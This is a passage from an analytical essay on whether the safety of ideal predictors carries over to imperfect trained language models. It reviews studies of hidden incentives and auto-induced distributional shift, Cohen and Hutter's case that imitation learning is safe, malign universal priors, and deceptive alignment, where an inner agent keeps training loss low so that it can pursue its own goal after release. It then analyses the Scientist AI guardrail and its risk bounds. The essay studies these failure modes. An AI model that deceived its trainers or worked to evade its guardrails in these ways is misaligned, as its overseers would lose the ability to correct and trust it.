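Another way to test a model's internals is to see what it learns easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which in Newton's law is proportional to both masses and to $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them.

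The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and not on distance. When they applied the same search to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

This is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks, because an ideal predictor of these orbits might not need forces either. Kepler predicted orbits from geometry before Newton explained them. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The sun's wobble could reveal a planet's mass, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun) to each side, and the model's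 coordinates came in steps of about 0.014 units. So the training data may have contained very little information about masses. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model clearly needed to predict positions.

The same researchers also tested simpler worlds by training networks on legal sequences, then on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the hidden state. They checked whether the networks gave the same answer whenever the state was the same. In the board game Othello, a transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 after learning to predict moves, and 0.708 without that training. The trained transformer's top move was legal only about 90% of the time, so it was still some way from the optimum. When they trained another network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right.

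Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks group situations by which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, alongside an accurate map. The grouping made the model's errors less harmful, because a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the right one too.

### Which side resembles web text?

The networks that matched an ideal predictor learned from small sources, with a steady supply of fresh examples and more than enough capacity. Researchers also tested them on inputs much like those in training. The taxi models suggest that how well the training data covers the source matters more than the source's size, since they all learned from the same streets.

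A small source isn't enough. One of the simple worlds was a line with only five positions, on which a token moves left, moves right or stays put. Every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, yet the transformer scored only 0.483 for giving the same answer in the same position on new tasks. Shai and colleagues used worlds about as small, but their test counts a network as a success if the right information is present inside it. This test also requires the network to use that information when it learns something new. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and only the stricter test bears directly on unfamiliar inputs.

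Web text has far more hidden structure than any of these sources, and nobody can compute the ideal beliefs for it. A language model is also at best close to the optimum for its capacity, so it has to leave something out. Web text covers some patterns much more thoroughly than others. Common grammar and easy arithmetic appear in so many combinations that a model may well learn the underlying rules, as the random-walk model learned the streets. Other text resembles the shortest routes, because people write for a purpose and leave most possible sentences unwritten. When Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to Othello, a model trained on championship games failed as soon as detours began, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly whatever the detours.

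The same study tested chatbots trained on web text, though these are now obsolete. It gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled who sat where, so those answers didn't reveal that it handled incomplete puzzles inconsistently. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

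The favourable results support the transfer claim most where training covers a type of input thoroughly, which is also where the bounds from loss are tightest. They support it much less for rare or new inputs, where the random-walk model lost track of its location despite having an accurate internal map.

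## The argument that training never favours harmful errors

Some researchers expect safety to carry over even to unfamiliar inputs, based mostly on how training pushes a model rather than on the network's inner workings. An imperfect predictor makes mistakes, but a large catastrophe usually needs many mistakes that work together, and training doesn't reward a mistake for its consequences.

With log loss, the push depends only on the model's probabilities and the text. If $z_x$ is the network's raw score for token $x$, which the network converts into a probability $q(x)$, then gradient descent on average pushes the score in proportion to

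$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_x}=p(x)-q(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the source's probability. If the source writes "yes" 70% of the time and the model outputs 0.6, the push is +0.1. It is the same size whether the model outputs 0.6 because it has seen too few examples or because a low number would mislead someone usefully.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare a difficult and harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. To bring it about reliably, a system needs a search guided by some signal that it is getting closer, and they propose to withhold that signal. They call training *consequence-invariant* if it never favours a predictor because of what its deployed predictions would bring about. (They also turn the argument into a formal bound, which the next section covers.)

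The argument doesn't cover harm that needs no coordination, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude. Training can favour a harmful error because the error fits the data better, as happened with the cart that hit the post. They claim only that the harm isn't the reason training favours the error.

### Ten easy questions

Finnveden proposed a test of this claim in his discussion with Shah. Suppose a network receives a small penalty whenever it predicts a certain wrong label, but the training procedure then gives it ten easy questions. The test is whether the network would learn to predict that label.

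Suppose the network's loss is 1 nat on an ordinary question, 1.5 when it gives the wrong label, and 0.1 on an easy question. A network that gives the wrong label and then gets ten easy questions has a total loss of $1.5+10\times 0.1=2.5$ nats over eleven questions, while one that answers properly has a total loss of 11. A system that minimised its total loss would give the wrong label.

Finnveden expected a network trained by gradient descent to avoid it, at least in the long run. If the question $z$ that the network receives depends on its earlier answers, and so on its parameters $\theta$, then the full effect of a change in $\theta$ on the loss $\ell$ has two parts:

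$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{better answers}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{d\theta}}_{\text{easier questions}}$$

Ordinary training calculates only the first part, because it treats each question as given. When the network gives the wrong label, the adjustment makes that label less likely, and the ten easy questions that follow do nothing to reinforce it. Finnveden allowed for a short-run exception. Easy questions produce small adjustments, so a network that uses the trick may change more slowly and last a little longer. He was also unsure what would happen if a *correct* label led to ten hard questions. He didn't think the network would learn to avoid the label, but training might never settle.

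Shah tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, though he said he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong. But he expected the opposite result if a developer added an outer loop to tune the *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training process such as the size of each adjustment. An outer loop trains several networks and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A network that used the trick would have an average loss of 0.23 nats, compared with 1 nat for one that didn't, so the loop would keep the first.

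Experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) support this. In one test, a predictor repeatedly estimated two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best estimate for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first number had no randomness at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. Networks trained with plain gradient descent learned to guess zero. Further tests added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of networks with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the networks then often learned to guess above 0.5 for the second number.

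This can also happen without an outer loop. In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward on the next move by a full point, but the researchers set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so the algorithm credited cooperation with points that came from having cooperated before. The test used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but it shows that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards may not be enough to prevent this behaviour.

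The researchers also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and also made the readers change faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were over 60% accurate, so tests on weak models wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers then tried moving the networks between copies of the environment, so that a different network benefited from each trick. This largely stopped the cheating in the two simple tests but didn't work well on the news site.

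Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve a system's score but the training method doesn't find it. In ordinary training on text already collected, no prediction can change the next document, so the incentive doesn't exist and even an outer loop can't reveal it. The incentive returns if developers let a model's outputs affect the data used to score it, for instance by releasing several versions and keeping the one that predicts its users best. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection for that reason.

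### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the researchers who designed the imitator that asks for help, make the fullest informal case for safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and let it die out. Nobody has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, "whereas an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well".

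Most of this describes the target of training, and the quoted clause is the transfer claim. There is also no record of how anyone behaves with total power, so an imitator in that position would have to extrapolate. The argument is stronger for the steps towards total control, because there is plenty of data on how people behave without it. Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for danger, and some of their replies rely much less than others on the imitator being nearly perfect.

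David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". An imitator might therefore explain some human actions as optimal ones and then act optimally, which could include seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human action looks like that. They add that a model of the whole dataset would be needlessly complicated if it predicted human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few. They expect an advanced algorithm to switch to a better explanation if it is only a small change away.

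This reply mainly concerns imitators close to the optimum. Training makes a change only if it noticeably lowers the loss, and failures on very rare prompts hardly affect the loss. Limited networks also often apply a rule from common cases to rare ones, as GPT-4 did with unusual messages in cipher.

In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined that a text model might treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that nothing would lead a model to adopt this premise unless someone supplied it. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors can't write a plan that would actually take over the world.

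The second half of this answer still holds if the imitator is imperfect, since a model that wrongly responds as if it were in a story would still write at roughly a human level. But it assumes that the model's ability stops at that level, whereas prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond it, as Yudkowsky's example of prime factors showed. A story that includes working computer commands could also do harm well short of extinction if someone connects the model to a computer.

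Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan, and Cohen and Hutter consider the further step that controlling humanity would be useful to this planner. They reply that people plan rather lazily and don't try to use every resource in reach. More fundamentally, a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. It can work out which emails a character should send to get computers built without sending any. To act on the real world, the routine would have to receive the network's own outputs as its list of actions, and imitating a human planner never requires that.

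This is the no-incentive argument applied to one part of a network, and it doesn't require low loss. An imperfect network could connect its planner wrongly, but training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

In an older argument, from 2008, Yudkowsky says that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and that the part of the predictor making those choices has accurate prediction as its goal. Since control over humanity would help with almost any goal, including this one, that part might try to gain control. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part needs to model only how its choices affect the calculation in progress. Before that calculation ends, its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computer. To model such outside effects, it would need an additional account of how its choices cause them, which wouldn't improve any prediction.

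They anticipate the objection that a good predictor already knows about computers on Earth, including its own. They reply that a planner must also represent what *would* happen if it chose differently, and that knowing about the world doesn't automatically provide this. This is one of their better replies for imperfect imitators. The networks trained by Wurgaft and colleagues came to use a more complex predictor only when it lowered their loss enough, and here the more complex belief wouldn't lower the loss.

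The other two arguments, about malign hypotheses and deceptive alignment, are harder to answer. Both concern a system that predicts accurately throughout training and makes its harmful errors later, when training can no longer correct them.

### Malign hypotheses

In 2016, Christiano raised the possibility of malign hypotheses in prediction from a universal prior, which gives a program of $k$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-k}$. Suppose two programs fit all the text so far. One describes the real source. The other simulates a world whose inhabitants have decided to copy that source until a moment they choose. If the second program is ten bits shorter, it starts with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times the weight of the first, and Bayes' rule can't change that ratio while both programs make the same predictions.

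When the simulated agents finally put all their probability on a different token, the true source has only 1/1,025 of the weight in the combined prediction. This adds $\ln 1025\approx 6.9$ nats to the loss and leaves the second program with no weight. The program can therefore add at most 6.9 nats in total, however long the text continues. Over a million tokens that is 0.0000069 nats per token, and with unlimited data the average goes to zero, which supports Shah's point that the problem comes from finite data.

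But the agents choose when to use those 6.9 nats. If the false token completes an instruction that people carry out before checking it, the correction comes too late. More data doesn't help before the agents defect either, because until then their program predicts every token perfectly.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why one might expect such programs to exist. (The Solomonoff prior is the best-known universal prior.) Very short programs can produce rich worlds, some of those worlds will contain agents with preferences, and those agents could gain by influencing anyone who relies on the prior. In a debate under Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano gave a more detailed account. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics is a tiny program, suspects that it exists inside someone's universal prior, and studies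 where such priors guide important decisions. It then uses a small part of its resources to produce the right data. Even if the civilisation had only a 1% chance of trying this, the program's weight in the prior would fall by only about 7 bits.

Cohen objected that the civilisation can't learn how its program turns events in its world into output. Intelligence doesn't help anyone guess something that leaves no evidence, and agents with sensible goals wouldn't spend effort on a blind guess. Christiano replied that the civilisation could try many routes at once, such as building a quadrillion cameras or arranging matter in clumps the size of stars. The honest program has to pick out one ordinary camera or dataset on Earth, which also takes a lot of bits.

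Cohen and Hutter add that the agents would also have to find Earth, by sampling from some range of important, exploitable worlds and happening to pick ours. A program that sampled from the same range directly, without simulating anyone, would predict just as well and should be shorter. This is a good argument against the malign program having the greater weight, and it applies even if the predictor never reaches the optimum, but it relies on a comparison of program lengths that nobody can carry out. Christiano himself considers his argument possibly correct, not likely correct, for the AI that people will actually build.

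In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the idealised argument applies to anything real. No computer can calculate a universal prior, so any usable predictor must approximate it. These approximations systematically favour fast programs rather than differing from the ideal at random, and a program that simulates a whole universe to predict some text is extremely slow.

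In the comments, nostalgebraist distinguished cases where a small departure from an idealisation has a small effect from *singular perturbations*, where any departure, however small, can change the result completely. For instance, the equation $\varepsilon x^2+x-1=0$ has a single solution, $x=1$, when $\varepsilon=0$. When $\varepsilon=0.001$, it has one solution near 0.999 and another near $-1001$. The transfer claim assumes that a small loss gap has only a small effect, which has to be shown separately for each property.

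A commenter defended the idealised model as a reasonable starting point. Chess programs can choose good moves even when they treat later moves as random, so a rough treatment of the deeper levels may not matter. The commenter also saw malign hypotheses as an extreme case of a more practical worry, that a learning algorithm will produce another optimiser inside the system it trains.

For trained networks, nostalgebraist's point about speed seems decisive against the literal story, because a network with a fixed amount of computation per token can't simulate a civilisation over billions of years. A scheme that did consult many hypotheses could use the safeguard Cohen and colleagues proposed, which is to ask a person whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. But the commenter's practical worry doesn't require a simulated universe.

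### Low training loss for another end

In 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors described *deceptive alignment*, in which a network contains an agent that has its own goal and understands it is in training. The agent keeps the training loss low by predicting well so that training won't change its goal, then pursues that goal after release.

The no-incentive argument doesn't rule this out. Training never rewards the agent's later harmful errors, but it rewards the agent's accurate predictions exactly as it would reward an honest imitator's. Suppose some parameters $\varphi$ affect the output only when a prompt mentions a date later than any in the training data. On the training data, $\partial L/\partial\varphi=0$, so the loss neither reinforces nor removes whatever those parameters do.

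Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, and that it claimed only that deception *might* occur. Hubinger thinks the argument covers every kind of machine learning, but Cohen and Hutter don't accept examples about one algorithm as evidence about another. They also argue that an agent inside an imitator would have little reason to form the necessary beliefs. Its predictions never depend on what happens after the next adjustment to the network, so it can treat each calculation as a complete world with no future, and it doesn't need an idea of itself as something that persists.

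Their most original reply is that training would tend to eliminate the agent. To imitate people well, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both pictures and recordings and then trains only on pictures. Its skill with recordings fades as the shared parameters adapt. The agent couldn't prevent the same thing from happening to it, because approving or rejecting the imitation gives it far too little control over thousands or millions of separate adjustments.

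This reply applies directly to imperfect imitators, and it gives a reason to think deception is less likely than its mere possibility suggests. As Cohen and Hutter say, it isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the agent and the imitating part share most of their parameters, training can't easily remove one without damaging the other. The comparison with recordings also assumes that training keeps changing the shared parameters. Where the gradient is zero, the agent's machinery can disappear only through some other pressure, such as a penalty on large parameters or competition for limited capacity.

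Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the question of whether such an agent exists. They argue that a serious plan needs a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, whatever causes it, and that such patterns should be rare among predictors at any level of loss. They acknowledge that an agent whose reasoning never appears in words would still be a concern.

### Model outputs in later training data

All these arguments treat the training data as fixed, which holds within a single training run but not across several. Kulveit has pointed out that people publish much of what language models write, and developers then collect it to train later models. Models therefore affect the world they learn to predict, though the feedback is slow because training happens only occasionally.

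In Kulveit's example, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on those texts, training strengthens any internal process that produces the same explanation, whether or not any part of the model aims for this outcome.

A simple calculation shows how far the source of the training data can move. Suppose 55% of texts explain the formula one way and 45% another, and users always take the model's more probable answer. If model output makes up 20% of the next training set and the rest keeps the previous set's proportions, the first explanation's share rises to $0.8\times 0.55+0.2=64\%$. After two more rounds it is 77%. Each model could be a perfect predictor of its own training data, with a loss gap of zero, while the data shift towards what models write.

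Over several generations, then, training does favour some outputs because of their effects, namely the ones that people copy. A persuasive falsehood could spread this way as easily as a good explanation. Bengio and colleagues rule out any reward within a run for influencing future data, but they let developers add the observed consequences to the dataset for a later run. Every run can then satisfy their rule while the series of runs behaves like a slow outer loop, especially if developers keep the designs that score best on each new collection of text.

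The loop is much weaker than the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It runs once per generation of models, other text dilutes it, and it selects for being copied, which isn't the same as serving a harmful plan. Kulveit expects it to grow stronger if models learn continuously or read the live internet, though he calls his predictions about the consequences speculative. The loop would also weaken Cohen and Hutter's reply that an agent inside an imitator never observes the network affecting the outside world, because a training set full of the network's earlier outputs and people's responses to them contains evidence of such effects.

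## Scientist AI: a bound on dangerous predictors before the optimum is reached

The no-incentive argument gives a reason to expect few coordinated harmful errors, but it doesn't establish how few. Bengio and colleagues turned it into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound applies at every step of training, however far the predictor is from the optimum. It concerns a design called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a safer path than building agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

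### The design

The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. A base model would instead estimate how likely people are to write those words.

To make this possible, the designers want to relabel the training text. They would label direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward" is true as a record even though the claim is false. The predictor must also estimate whether the claim itself is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The predictor should therefore learn about liars from the lies in its data without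 learning to lie itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what this relabelling must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, $P_n$, obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on the $n$ records in the dataset. Ideally, the prior favours short descriptions. $P_n$ is optimal in the "best given finite data" sense from the start of the report. This differs from the true distribution of the source, so $P_n$ can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. More computation brings the predictor closer to $P_n$, while more data changes $P_n$ itself.

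A separate program, the guardrail, releases or withholds each answer. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then queries the same predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees that number and if the user sees nothing. If the predictor estimates that releasing the number carries a 30% chance of disaster, the guardrail withholds it. In general, the guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a threshold $\alpha$.

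Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a predictor that underestimates harm also disables the check on its answers.

### Safe in the limit, or safe at every step

Let $H$ be a harmful event that the designers have chosen, and let $\gamma_Q$ be the predictor $Q$ behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues measure the risk of $Q$ by comparing its use with a policy of never answering:

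$$a_H(Q)=\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{use }\gamma_Q)-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{never answer})\bigr).$$

Here, $Q$ is *dangerous* if using it raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. For example, if using the predictor raises the probability of $H$ from 1% to 2%, the log-odds of $H$ rise by 0.70, so the predictor is dangerous under a limit of 0.5.

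An appendix gives a simple result about the optimum. If training brings $Q$ ever closer to $P_n$, and if $P_n$ behind its guardrail is safe, then the risk of the trained predictor ends up within the limit:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}a_H(Q_t)=a_H(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

This argument has the same form as Hubinger's argument about HCH, with convergence added as a premise. It does not establish anything about a predictor at any particular step. It also assumes that no important answer lies exactly on the guardrail's threshold. The posterior would withhold such an answer, but a predictor with a very slightly lower estimate would release it.

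The safety of the posterior is also an assumption. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many small risks can add up. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.009, the total rise could be 9. That would raise a one-in-a-million probability of harm to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers must check or assume that risks don't accumulate this way.

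Their main result, Theorem 5.26, deals with the predictors that training passes through before it reaches the limit. Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of predictors after $t$ training steps, which varies with the random starting point and the order of the data. Before training, it is $\nu_0$. The theorem sorts predictors into *loss bands*, each containing all predictors whose loss lies within one narrow interval, and uses two quantities:

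- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

With $\mathcal A$ for the set of dangerous predictors, the theorem is

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To prove it, add up the dangerous predictors band by band. In each band $B$, the dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its initial value, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. So

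$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)=\sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}},$$

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. Some made-up numbers show how it works.

| Band | Chance that the trained predictor is here | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 10% | 0.1 in a million | 1 in a million |
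| Medium loss | 30% | 1 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Low loss | 60% | 2 in a million | 100 in a million |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 2 in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, so the bound is 100 in a million. The true probability of a dangerous predictor is about 66 in a million.

The theorem doesn't rely on the transfer claim. It would hold even if a predictor with low loss could behave very differently from the posterior, as long as few predictors at that loss differed from it in a dangerous way. But a useful bound still requires a safe optimum, because if the posterior itself were dangerous, the bands nearest to it would contain mostly dangerous predictors and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1.

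### What the proof leaves to the assumptions

The proof doesn't use the Bayesian target, the relabelled text or consequence-invariant training, so it works for any loss function and any set of predictors, even if a developer deliberately trains for harm. If one predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and training makes all of them dangerous, then $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a million and the theorem correctly bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor at 1. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the theorem "algebraic" once they assume a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$. The argument for safety therefore consists of the reasons for thinking that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

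Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep $C_{\text{bad}}$ small. Bengio and colleagues back up the informal rule from the previous section with a formal definition, which uses a symmetry. Take any relabelling $\sigma$ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and doesn't change any prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictor before an update has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards. With $T(Q\to Q')$ for the probability that one update turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$, this means that

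$$T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=T(Q\to Q').$$

The paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. A published forecast of 0.6 for the chance of a step to the right makes that chance 0.6, and the same goes for any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75. Every such forecast is accurate, so a predictor could make no errors and still steer the marker to position 5, by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

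Swapping left and right is one of the allowed relabellings. A predictor that respects this symmetry and outputs 0.75 at position 3 must output 0.25 at position −3, so it would push the marker away from 5 when it starts left of 0. It can't steer towards 5 from both sides, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

The definition constrains training, though, so an individual trained predictor can still be asymmetric. If the starting distribution is also symmetric, training is equally likely to produce a predictor that steers to 5 and one that steers to −5, which by itself limits the chance of steering to 5 to one half. With 1,000 interchangeable targets, the limit would be one in 1,000. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives a harmful outcome has, which Bengio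 and colleagues call "a critical caveat that we do not analyze". It is hard to see what the alternatives would be for an event such as a system disabling its own off switch, because most ways of rearranging the future to make this event harmless would also change its probability.

The main reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is still informal. Training has no signal that points directly to dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only through an accidental link with something it does respond to, such as gradient size or loss curvature. Training does favour some networks in a loss band over others. For example, small transformers trained by gradient descent developed a linear representation of an ideal observer's beliefs, which a hand-built network with equally good predictions lacked. Whether training also favours dangerous predictors is an empirical question. Bengio and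 colleagues suggest testing this by picking a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour and checking whether gradients, curvature and similar features predict it among networks with the same loss.

### The sparsity lemma

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is geometric. List a predictor's errors relative to the posterior, one number for each of $d$ questions. Predictors in one narrow band have errors of about the same total size, so in the simplest case their lists form a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Only $m$ of the questions matter for the harm. Let $v$ be the share of the total squared error that falls on those $m$ questions. If the predictors are spread evenly over the sphere, $v$ averages $m/d$, and a predictor is dangerous only if $v$ reaches some higher threshold $v^*$. The lemma in the paper states that

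$$\Pr(v\ge v^*)\le\exp\!\left[-\frac d2\,D\!\left(v^*\,\Big\|\,\frac md\right)\right],\qquad D(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions matter for harm and the threshold is 0.05. On average, 1% of the error falls on these 100 questions, so a dangerous predictor must have five times that share on them. Here $D(0.05\|0.01)\approx0.0413$, and multiplying by 5,000 gives an exponent of about 206, so the bound is about $e^{-206}$.

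By my calculation, that figure is too small because the formula has the two arguments of $D$ in the wrong order. With $m=2$, the exact probability is $(1-v^*)^{(d-2)/2}$. For 10,000 questions and a threshold of 0.01, this is about $e^{-50}$, which exceeds the lemma's bound of $e^{-147}$. The standard bound for this problem uses $D(m/d\,\|\,v^*)$. In the original example, $D(0.01\|0.05)\approx0.0247$, which gives a bound of about $e^{-124}$, or $10^{-54}$. Theorem 5.26 doesn't depend on the lemma, and $10^{-54}$ is still negligible, so this error matters much less than the assumptions behind the calculation.

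Real networks aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the paper adds corrections. Its more detailed bound for a single band has the form

$$\exp\bigl[K_{\text{train}}+K_{\text{init}}+\ln N-d\,\Psi\bigr].$$

$N$ is the number of different error patterns that could lead to the harm. $K_{\text{init}}$ measures how much more often the starting distribution produces them than an even spread would, and $K_{\text{train}}$ measures how far training can concentrate on them. The last term is the sparsity, which is 124 in the corrected example. Bengio and colleagues expect $\ln N$ and $K_{\text{train}}$ to grow in proportion to $m$, the number of questions that matter for harm. If each equaled $m$, they would add 200 to the exponent in that example, and the bound would exceed 1.

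They expect the sparsity term to be far larger than these corrections because the number of possible questions is astronomical. But extra questions help only if the threshold stays at the same share of the total error. With a million questions and the threshold still at 0.05, the corrected bound falls to about $e^{-25{,}000}$. However, extra questions also add errors, so the same 100 harmful mistakes make up a smaller share of the total. If the harmful errors need only five times the average squared size, the threshold for a million questions is 0.0005, and the bound is about $e^{-120}$, almost the same as before. In this model, dangerous predictors are rare when the mistakes they need are much larger than typical ones. Lowering the typical error makes these predictors rarer, but merely adding irrelevant questions does not.

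### One cause for many mistakes

To show how unlikely a coordinated failure would be, Bengio and colleagues imagine their predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 unsafe replies to each of them, all of which the guardrail would have to approve. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is

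$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The paper describes the figure as illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This is correct, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is defined as the real share of dangerous predictors, whatever the reason for their mistakes. But without independence, the illustration gives no reason to think that this share is tiny.

Suppose that one predictor in 1,000 holds a single false belief that makes it approve all 10,000 replies. This number is my own, like the calculation that follows. The share of dangerous predictors is then at least

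$$10^{-3}+(1-10^{-3})\times10^{-20{,}000}\approx10^{-3}.$$

If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, the theorem can't guarantee a probability below 5%. The calculation no longer depends on the number of mistakes, only on the probability of their common cause.

The same thing happens to the sparsity lemma. Suppose the 10,000 questions and the average error of each stay the same, but one belief determines the 100 errors that matter, so they are all equal. Their share of the total then reaches 5% whenever their common value is more than about 2.3 standard deviations from zero. This happens about 2% of the time, compared with a probability of less than $10^{-53}$ for independent errors. In half of these cases the predictor overestimates the harm, which is safe, so the dangerous cases occur about 1% of the time.

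Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry can fail in this way, warning that the sparsity term "can collapse" if harmful errors line up with *flat directions* of the loss, which are changes to a predictor that hardly affect its loss. One band can therefore contain a great many predictors that differ along these directions. A shared false belief about a rarely tested subject would be such a direction.

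Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that constant reassurance makes some users dangerously dependent. If the hypothesis is true, a certain style of reply raises the risk of harm from 1% to 30%. The posterior then estimates the risk from such a reply at 3.9%. The log-odds are about 1.4 higher than at 1%, so a guardrail that allows a rise of at most 0.5 withholds the reply. A predictor that has dropped the hypothesis estimates 1% for every such reply and approves them all. This error adds only 0.025 nats of loss on each affected question. If safety questions make up 5% of training and the affected questions are 1% of those, the average loss rises by about 0.00001 nats.

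An imperfect network could easily make this kind of mistake. The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on urns used the simpler of two predictors until the more complex one lowered their loss enough to justify its complexity. Including a hypothesis that is probably false and affects few questions reduces the loss very little. Training could therefore favour the predictor that omits it, even without rewarding the resulting harm, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be large as well. In emergent misalignment, which the next section covers, training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour on many others. This is further evidence that a network's answers can shift together.

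Separately trained networks make some of the same errors, which suggests that errors aren't spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If they were, two networks would almost never err in similar directions, and pooling their predictions would cancel most of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that pooling removes less than half of the loss gap in language models. Some of the shared error comes from limited data and wouldn't count as error relative to a posterior based on the same data, but errors from limited capacity and training would.

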